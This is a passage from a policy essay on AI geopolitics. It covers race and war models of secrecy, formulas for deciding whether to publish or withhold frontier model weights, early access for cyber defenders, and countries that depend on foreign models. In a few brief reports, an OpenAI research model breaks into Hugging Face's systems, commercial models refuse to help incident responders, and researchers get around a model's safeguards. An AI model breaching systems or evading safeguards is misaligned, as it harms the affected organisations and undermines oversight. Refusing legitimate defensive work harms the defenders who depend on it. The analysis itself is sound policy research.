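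Two of the three RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, would rather reduce what a state stands to lose if a rival gets ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states race because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In the race models, a country that can withstand a rival's lead has lower enmity because it has less to lose. Its government has less reason to cut safety measures or to attack, whether or not it can see what the rival is doing.

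### When secrecy makes a race faster

The race models and the war models are more useful together than alone. If the leader is far ahead but rivals think the race is close, secrecy encourages them to hurry, and the truth would probably slow them down. The same is true if they wrongly believe that someone else is ahead, as the Americans did in the late 1950s. If the race really is close, a small lead would decide it and the rivals are hostile, revealing everyone's progress encourages both sides to drop their precautions. Secrecy is then safer, provided nobody responds to it with force.

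Hostility also affects how a rival responds to being behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, while a highly hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners on safety.

The possibility of war complicates the case of a leader who is far ahead. In a race model, a rival that sees a large lead gives up. If the lead threatens the rival's survival, however, seeing it may persuade the rival to attack while it still can. In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect transparency keeps the peace because the threat of attack stops the state from starting its project. Transparency cannot prevent war in this way once the project is nearly finished. A government would therefore reduce the risk of war more by being open about a project early than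 by announcing it near the end.

Competition over today's frontier models is closer to the race case than to the war case. Rivals get a substitute for most abilities within months, so losing one round does them little harm. Luck matters, though probably less than in early nuclear research, because laboratories can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model. Several companies in two countries are also racing, and adding teams raises the danger in most of Armstrong's settings. If AI begins to do most AI research, one round could start to matter more than the next. The theoretical models that favour secrecy would then fit better, as would those in which secrecy provokes an attack.

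### The American and Chinese moves of 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how rivals respond when they can see they are behind. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, there were calls for a Chinese equivalent, so a visible lead didn't persuade China to give up. That doesn't contradict the race models, because a state in those models races only once, whereas China could expect to catch up within a year or so. The calls are also little evidence about speed, because Chinese companies had been trying to match American ones long before April, and nobody outside them knows whether they are now working faster than they otherwise would have.

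The public record doesn't show a race to drop safety in response, at least in what companies released. Some Chinese companies even weakened the hacking skills of their open models. But that step addresses misuse by customers, while the danger in models of arms races comes from laboratories testing and controlling their own systems too carelessly. Outsiders can see little of that work in either country.

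In the final June order, Washington asked developers for a much shorter period of early government access than it had in a previous draft. It may have shortened the period because it feared losing a race or because companies objected to the delay. The order itself does not show which reason applied.

Each government also made it harder for the other to follow its work on AI. The United States has kept its framework for early access to models private, so Beijing can't tell which models American agencies get first or for how long. China's draft export rules could one day let officials block the release of a model's weights. Open weights have let American and British evaluators examine Chinese models as closely as they like. If Beijing stopped such releases, foreign analysts could still test the hosted versions, but they would know less about what the models could do without filters and nothing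 about models that companies kept in-house.

So far, worst-case guesses about secret models have led to more talk than action. The member of the US-China Commission who assumed in 2025 that China's best models were "behind the curtain" was making the same kind of guess as American analysts before 1961, although he called it a precaution. No known American measure of 2026 is based on a belief that China has a secret model far ahead of its public ones. China's reported fears that summer were about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced and American officials had discussed in public. The measures that followed on both sides were tests, licences and export lists, which governments use to manage or protect a lead. None of them amounts to a threat of sabotage.

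## When is it safer to publish a model than to withhold it?

The race and war models cover states that are still trying to build a technology. Once a frontier AI model exists, its owner, a company or a state, has to decide whether to publish the weights. Publishing them gives the model to both attackers and defenders, most of whom would otherwise not have it. Researchers have argued for nearly ten years about which side gains more. The answer depends largely on who would soon have a similar model anyway.

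### The argument over open research

The debate took shape in 2017, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether AI developers should share their work. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were then publishing much of their research. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas promptly. He expected this to do good in the short run because more people could use the latest techniques at little cost.

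Bostrom worried that openness would make the last stage of a race to superintelligence closer, because competitors who share the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. In a close race, a leader that took six more months to finish and test its means of controlling the system would lose its lead, perhaps to a less careful competitor. The same would happen if it used a safe version that ran a hundred times slower. But Bostrom also thought openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the gains from AI to itself.

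He also distinguished several kinds of openness. He considered sharing safety techniques almost certainly good. Openness about what a system can do would help society prepare, but it would also help a government see when to nationalise a project. Openness about code would make nationalisation less likely, since the work would already be spread among many groups.

A developer could also start open and close later, when openness became dangerous. Bostrom pointed out that this weakens one of the main reasons for being open, because a promise to share isn't credible if the developer can reverse it. China's draft export rules raise the same problem, because foreign users can keep the Chinese weights they have downloaded but can't count on getting later ones.

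The 2017 argument now needs some adjustment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so the open research culture that Bostrom described no longer covers the frontier. Publishing weights also gives away more than publishing an algorithm, because a rival that has only the algorithm must still pay to train a model.

### Attackers, defenders and the software analogy

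In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. Critics used the same analogy to argue for publishing at once. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that attackers could build one too.

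Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that lessons from publishing software flaws might not carry over to AI. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders because attackers would probably have found it anyway, the maker can write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design, by contrast, would help a country build a bomb without helping anyone build better shelters.

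Under their framework, the safety of publishing depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It also depends on whether defenders would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence would be to spread. Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it. For model weights, those are the people who can use the model but couldn't have paid to train it.

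Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

The software analogy has since become more apt in one way, because frontier models now find and exploit software flaws themselves. But defenders have lost some of the advantages that Shevlane and Dafoe described. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues note in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) that attackers can now turn a published fix into a working attack in hours rather than days or weeks, and that AI lets many people find the same flaw independently and cheaply.

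The 2020 framework also leaves out two things that matter between states. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask instead what rule the whole field should follow. That makes sense for a profession that can agree on a rule, but a government can't assume its rivals will follow one. The framework also sets aside the military instability that the spread of a technology can cause.

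### The American report of 2024

In 2024, *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warned that published American weights could help China and other "countries of concern" build military and intelligence systems. They could also undercut US chip controls, because a country that couldn't get enough chips to train a strong model could run one that an American company had trained. But the agency also expected that publishing the weights would lead foreign developers to build on American models instead of Chinese ones and give the United States more influence over international norms.

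NTIA's *Policy Approaches* weighed three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The main objection to restriction was that it would achieve little if other countries with capable developers didn't also restrict publication. Investment and talent might also move to those countries. The agency recommended monitoring and advised against immediate restrictions. It admitted that nobody knew how much open weights added to the capabilities of rival armed forces.

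In 2024 the NTIA said that many open American models were better than most closed models from other countries. The best open models now come from China, so American limits on open weights would deny Beijing much less than they would have in 2024. Chinese companies have also gained some of the influence that the agency hoped foreign users would bring the United States.

### Who would get a similar model anyway

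Commey treats the question of attackers' other routes as a calculation. The owner of a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence has four options. It can keep control of the model, offering at most hosted or approved access; give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later; publish the weights at once with safeguards built in; or publish them with very few safeguards.

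Publishing or withholding a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the owner withholds the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including software maintainers, companies and hospitals, are scattered, and many have few other ways to get a strong model.

Nobody knows when a group will find a substitute, so Commey treats the time as random, with the same chance of success at every moment. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months.

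If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

For example, the adversaries' 0.95 might consist of 0.20 from theft, 0.30 from distillation and 0.45 from another developer's release. Perfect security against theft would then cut the total to 0.75 and lengthen the average wait from 12.6 months to 16, a gain of less than four months. The rule doesn't apply to things an adversary needs at the same time. An agency that needs both the weights and the chips must wait for whichever comes later.

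Commey then measures how much access each group has over time, counting early access for more than late access. With a discount rate ρ, a group's expected access while the owner withholds the model is

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

He sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. The adversaries' figure is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and the defenders' is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. A group that had the model from the first day would score 1 / 0.35, or about 2.86.

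Because A always rises with λ, withholding gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. This is Commey's main result. It reverses the usual view that withholding protects defenders, but it doesn't show that publishing is better. Publishing would raise both groups' discounted access to 2.86, a gain of 0.95 for defenders and 0.77 for sophisticated adversaries. It would also give the model to opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have almost no way to get it.

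The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so publishing still helps adversaries slightly more than defenders after a year.

In a simplified version, there is at most one speed of substitution at which the best policy switches from control to publication. Let θ be the yearly advantage of control if adversaries had no other route, as a share of the harm they would do with the model each year. Publishing becomes better once the adversaries' rate passes

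λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

At θ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.53 a year, so publishing is safer if adversaries would find a substitute within about 23 months on average. At θ = 0.8, they would have to find one within about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, withholding is safer however quickly they would find one.

### Which policy comes out best

The full calculation also includes the harm from opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wider access, the value of having many defenders, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights. Harm grows more than proportionally with adversaries' lead over defenders. With Commey's illustrative values, giving defenders the model first scores best, and publishing with safeguards is a close second.

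To see how much this depended on the values he had picked, Commey repeated the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the illustrative values (higher is better) | Share of settings in which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Published weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Published weights with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

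The shares depend heavily on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins in only 7.7% of settings when he narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when he widens them. With the wider ranges, publishing with safeguards wins in 33.4%, so the two are nearly tied. In 118 of the 642 settings where the defenders-first policy came out on top, it beat the next-best policy by less than 0.01.

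How often controlled access wins depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the adversaries' speed, which decides Commey's main result. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of settings when misuse is lowest and 38.2% when it is highest, compared with 25.3% when adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they are fastest. A government using this method should therefore work at least as hard to estimate how many small criminals would use a published model as to estimate how fast a rival state could copy it.

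The calculation also slightly favours publication, because Commey varies how much more general benefit publishing brings than control but never tests a case where control brings more. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, including how long a particular agency would take to obtain and start using a substitute.

### Giving defenders a head start

Letting defenders use a model first works only if they finish in time. If selected defenders put their protection in place at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the owner publishes after τ years, the chance that a typical defender acts before either happens is

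P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

With Commey's values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year window gives a chance of 2.5 / 3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)), or about 0.70. A six-month window gives about 0.60, and even an endless one gives only 0.72, because a longer window can't help a defender whom the adversary has already beaten. The defenders' speed matters more than the length of the window. If they worked at a rate of 0.5 while adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 4, the chance in a one-year window would be 0.11.

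Rivals may be faster than Commey assumes. If they took seven and a half months on average, the middle of the six-to-nine-month lead estimated earlier for a withheld model, the chance in a one-year window would fall to 60%. That figure applies to one defender's work, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the world's computers would be safe.

Landolt and colleagues look more closely at why defenders need the time, using a game in which a company decides how long to keep a new model from attackers while defenders use it. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and send it out. Users then take about nine weeks to install the fix. Each step has some chance of success each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

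The averages below are calculated from the rates Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and its stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, when each side works on one flaw. They don't account for the attacker's other option, studying a published fix.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender sends out a fix after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
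| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the attacker | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the fix comes before the attack. Landolt and colleagues find the same pattern in their full game. As both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving defenders early access cut their losses by more than a quarter.

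Their best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. When they varied their estimates, early access beat both immediate release and a complete embargo in 80% to 95% of cases. Anthropic waited nine weeks between giving Mythos Preview to its first partners in April and releasing Fable 5 to the public, but the public version had filters, so attackers didn't get the model's full capabilities at that point. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

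The exact number of days is not very reliable. Landolt and colleagues had no public figures for the cost of delay, so they assumed one, and the best window shrinks as that cost rises. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated the weekly rates from test results. In the game, attackers also can't get a substitute until the window closes, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on sale soon after Mythos Preview. Unlike Commey's formula, the game doesn't allow for such a release, so its windows are probably too long when several companies are closely matched.

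### If the rival already has a substitute

A rival state may already have an equally good model, because it built one, stole one or downloaded one from a third country. Withholding then does nothing to that state and can only affect everyone else. Commey compares control with publishing weights that have safeguards, and publishing is better if

Δb + Δh > Δm + ρ × ΔI

Here Δb is the extra general benefit each year, Δh the harm that defenders prevent because they have the model, Δm the extra opportunistic misuse, and ΔI the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights.

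His illustrative values are 0.26 for Δb, 0.21 for Δm and 0.13 for ρ × ΔI, so publishing is safer if defenders can prevent harm of more than about 0.08 a year. That is roughly a seventh of the misuse he expects each year from weights with few safeguards. This threshold applies only if the rival's model is equivalent for the dangerous task. Kimi K3, for example, was a good substitute in web design but a poor one in hacking.

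### Rivals who care about being ahead

Commey ranks the policies for a single social planner who adds up everyone's benefits and harms. A government that withholds a model has different aims. If a published model helped a Chinese hospital fix a flaw in its software, the planner would count that as a gain, but an American intelligence agency that had hoped to use the flaw might count it as a loss. A Chinese agency might see a fix at an American hospital the same way.

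If such an agency kept a model like Mythos Preview for attack, it would have an exploit after about seven weeks, while its targets would need about thirteen to send out a fix (last row of the table above). Landolt and colleagues don't consider this case, because their company never gives the model to attackers alone. But a rival that saw a state withhold a model would have to consider it, and couldn't easily tell whether the state was fixing flaws or collecting them for attacks.

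*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models competition in a way that is closer to how rivals think. The players can be companies or countries, and each wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor, or the smallest gap behind it. Publishing brings a player benefits such as outside improvements and easier recruitment, but its rivals gain too. A player therefore publishes only if it gains more than whichever rival ends up strongest.

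Suppose three developers have progress scores of 100, 90 and 60, and publishing a model adds 5 points to the publisher's score. If the leader publishes, the second developer might learn enough to gain 12 points. The leader's margin would shrink from 10 points to 3, so the leader withholds its model. If the last developer publishes, the leader might gain only 2 points from the weaker model. The last developer would then trail by 37 points instead of 40, so it publishes.

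This fits the way Chinese companies published their weights while the American leaders withheld theirs. It also suggests why a follower might stop publishing. As its models improve, the leaders can learn more from them, until the follower loses more by publishing than it gains. Beijing drafted its export rules as Chinese models were catching up, although the security worries described earlier could explain the timing just as well. The January 2025 economic study *Open Sourcing GPTs* similarly predicts that a company is more likely to keep its model closed when it has a larger quality lead over open alternatives.

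Commey's planner and these rivals can disagree about the same release. In the example, total progress would rise by at least 17 points if the leader published, but the leader would still refuse. However, Mladenovic and colleagues leave out misuse and assume that the players already know what each would gain from a release. None of the three frameworks includes the possibility that a rival responds to withholding by trying harder to catch up. In Commey's, adversaries choose how much effort to put into finding a substitute, but that effort doesn't depend on how strictly the owner withholds the model. Withholding a model might therefore speed up the search for a substitute, and these frameworks would miss that effect.

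### The case for withholding and the reply

The case for withholding a model looks strongest when many potential attackers have no other way to get the capability. Publishing gives them all permanent access, while an owner that waits can still publish later. Hosting a model also helps its owner stop attackers. OpenAI told the NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

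Between states, the argument is stronger while China is short of chips, because published American weights would spare its companies the training run.

The usual argument against withholding a model is that rivals will soon have something similar. Commey makes the better argument that delay protects people only if defenders use the time. He would tie a defenders-first release to milestones such as tested fixes and protected systems. An owner can also find reasons to keep waiting. A company earns money from hosted access whether or not the delay improves security, and a state may enjoy its lead. Being able to publish later matters little if the owner doesn't intend to do so.

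### The case for publishing and the reply

The argument for publishing is that owners who withhold a model can exclude or hinder defenders. After an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the response team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Commey recounts that the team first tried frontier models from commercial providers, which refused because the requests contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

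Supporters of openness add that withholding models gives up influence. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that American fear of open models is causing the United States to lose ground to China. It puts GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That comparison is too generous for hacking, where British government tests put the same model months behind. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, contrasted a US government that wanted to restrict access to AI with a Chinese government that was using open models to spread its technology. He wrote in July, and the contrast has weakened since China published its draft export rules, though Chinese companies still publish far stronger weights than American ones.

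The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders need models they control, but weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and other critical organisations could keep a vetted copy of an unpublished model on their own machines. A provider could also offer an emergency mode to responders it has already identified.

Publishing a model may not help small defenders, because most hospitals, unlike a state agency, can't get enough chips to run one as large as Kimi K3. When Commey adds a delay between downloading a model and using it, immediate publication is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

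The evidence from 2026 differs by ability. Rivals caught up in web design within weeks, so withholding weights to protect that skill would achieve very little. By early December, no Chinese company had released a model that matched Mythos at hacking, so publishing Mythos's weights then would have given a real advantage to Beijing and to criminals with enough chips. Giving defenders a head start, including those in other countries, was safer. But by October the open-weight GLM-5.3 could already cheaply turn published fixes into working attacks, so for that skill, keeping Mythos's weights secret no longer held attackers back.

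## What happens to countries that depend on other countries' models?

Most governments will never have a frontier model of their own to publish or withhold. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and made all fifty top-ranked models, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Other countries mostly rent a hosted model or download one whose weights are public.

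### How access becomes leverage

A government can cut off a hosted model overnight. When the June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, businesses using it through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's own customers. Some were in the middle of a task. Customers had little legal remedy, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

Some firms depend on hosted models for their whole product. Lovable, a Swedish start-up valued at $6.6 billion, lets people build apps by chatting with an AI. It sends their requests to models made by Anthropic and Google (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026, *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*). The June directive named only Anthropic's two newest models, but an order covering every American model would have left Lovable without the models it runs on.

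Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a theory from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied bank messaging and the internet. A state at the centre of a network can cut others off and watch what passes through. A hosted model gives the provider's home government both powers, since the provider can close accounts and read what customers type.

A government that cuts off foreign access to its models can restore it for some countries and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China while securing a framework for a huge AI campus.

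A supplier can't take back weights that a country has already downloaded, so its power comes from control over the next release, as *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues. The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by about six and a half months, so a country that downloaded the best Chinese model today and never got another would be about 18 months behind the frontier in a year. Its systems would keep working, but the advantage of attackers with newer models would grow every month.

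A third government can also interfere with a country's access to models. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. If it applied them to American cloud companies, a country that ran its Chinese fallback on an American cloud could lose its main model and its fallback at once. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights at home, with enough chips to run them.

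### The allies after the June cut-off

Two European projects predate the June directive, though they could easily be read as replies to it. On 3 June the European Commission proposed new laws on chips, cloud computing and AI (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The package responded to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi on European competitiveness, according to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the package's large sums, such as €200 billion for data centres by 2036, are mostly targets for money that the EU hopes to attract.

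The British project also came a few days before the cut-off. Cosine, a start-up, recruited BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others to help design Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that the partners signed memoranda of understanding, which usually do not commit anyone to buying anything. Cosine aimed to deliver the model in late 2026, and it was still in development in late October, according to techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*.

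The cut-off made both projects more urgent. A Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might vanish overnight. The G7 leaders met at Évian that week and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026), but nothing conclusive came of it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that when European leaders met President Trump and the heads of the AI companies there, they didn't discuss the directive itself.

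The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't match Mythos or Fable whatever it spent. He proposed securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's plan is cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped in June. The order came from the US government, so only a promise from that government would have helped.

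Businesses were calmer than politicians. Francesca Musiani, of France's national research centre, said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European firms were putting productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. The article also cites new deals that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google, but these are weaker evidence because both date from May, before anyone had switched anything off.

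### What a model of one's own costs

Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly forty billion. But better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months.

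These rates give a rough idea of how far behind a thriftier state would be. Suppose the leaders spend r times as much on a run as the state does, their costs grow by a factor g each year, and algorithms make a fixed ability h times cheaper each year. The leaders' model of t years ago cost them g^t times less than their current one, and copying it today would be cheaper again by h^t. The state's lag in years is therefore

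t = ln(r) / ln(g × h)

With g = 3.5 and h = 2.8, a state that spends a tenth as much as the leaders trails by about one year, and a state that spends a hundredth as much trails by about two. Either state must raise its spending 3.5-fold every year to keep from falling further behind. The formula also assumes that the state's engineers know everything the leaders' engineers know, which spending alone can't ensure.

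Training a national model is poor value while Chinese companies give away models that trail the frontier by about six months. It makes sense mainly in case those releases stop, or for work where a government won't trust foreign weights.

Other kinds of independence are much cheaper. The first three rows below use Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates of what a state without frontier companies can afford.

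| What the state pays for | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at home that run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier cutting off access |
| An open model adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Companies ignoring a small market |
| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions a year | Not knowing what a model can do |
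| One frontier training run | Over $1 billion by 2027, and rising | Waiting for someone else's next release |

Even rich states that aim higher remain dependent on other countries. The Emirates have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but they still use American chips. The EU plans "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but it will import the chips and pay roughly double the American price for industrial electricity. About 70% of the national projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

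Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* reports that in September a group of British companies, including Cosine and BT, asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years. Both companies could expect some of the business. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain is already buying what it can afford and that its remaining problem is diplomatic. It can't buy a guarantee that Washington won't cut off its access to American models.

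### National models on Chinese foundations

In March the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, partly with money from the government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese laboratory Abeja built another government-funded model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen. Japan and Singapore are rich democracies with close ties to Washington, and they chose Chinese weights because they needed a strong model they could alter.

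For now the dependence is limited. Sharma notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese foundations, and that a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet locked in. Switching gets harder as engineers build more tools and adapted models on one model family. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

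Chips and cloud services can make a country more dependent on a foreign supplier than model weights do. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma compares the Chinese approach to Huawei's earlier sales of cheap telephone networks, which Washington is still paying to remove from rural America. No one has publicly confirmed that Beijing ever used a backdoor in that equipment for spying. She thinks the power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to.

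### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia but no G7 or EU members, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The organisation's members are formally equal. According to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article by Anna Sytnik (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, each state has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. But the headquarters are in Shanghai, and the agreement doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor may provide. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. By August it had 38 founding members.

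Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the development bank that Beijing launched a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. Beijing also plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums it leads or belongs to, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that take the models to accept in return the technical standards that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

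WAICO doesn't guarantee its members any weights. Xi Jinping's speech and the founding announcement stressed openness without committing China to publish models, according to CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in *AI Under Heaven—01* that Xi's promise is vague enough for China to leave out frontier models if it needs to. The draft export rules offer easier terms to WAICO members, so Beijing could come to use the organisation to ration models as well as share them.

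The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to keep chip and AI supply chains out of Chinese control. Kazakhstan has joined both this group and the Chinese one. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that states in the Chinese group could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the officials send it, countries that now hedge between the two suppliers would have to choose one.

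### What a withholding state gives up

Withholding a model's weights has different consequences for a state than withholding access to the model. American companies that withhold their weights from everyone still have many foreign customers, but those customers leave when they stop trusting that the service will remain available.

Satellite navigation is an earlier case of countries depending on another country's technology. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a warning, since even close allies didn't trust American assurances. But the United States lost its monopoly slowly. Galileo only began service in 2016, and phones still use GPS alongside the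 other systems. A dependent country can replace an AI model much faster, by downloading another one.

A state that withholds a model's weights loses some influence over standards. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said suited the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it was released in spring 2026. If programmers abroad build on such models, Chinese chips will be easier to sell to them. Closed American models don't help sell American chips in this way, which is one reason Nvidia publishes open models of its own.

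The owner also loses outside testers. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards within days of its public release, but outsiders couldn't test a model that only an intelligence agency could use. RUSI notes that independent evaluators will need deeper access as models improve, and that companies and governments still don't agree on how much access is enough.

In July a large group of companies signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. By August the signatories included most of the American AI industry.

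Nearly all the letter's signatories stood to gain. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a downloaded model. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, Hugging Face distributes the files, Meta and Mistral publish weights themselves, and start-ups want cheap models. OpenAI and Google signed later, although both keep their best weights secret and the letter includes no request that they publish them. Anthropic is not among the signatories. This self-interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it makes the number of signatories weak evidence that they are right.

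### Spreading a technology or inventing it first

The letter also argues that America will win the AI era by spreading the technology through factories, hospitals and farms. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest historical case for this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which change many industries over decades. He argues that countries rose by spreading these technologies most widely, whether or not they were first to develop them.

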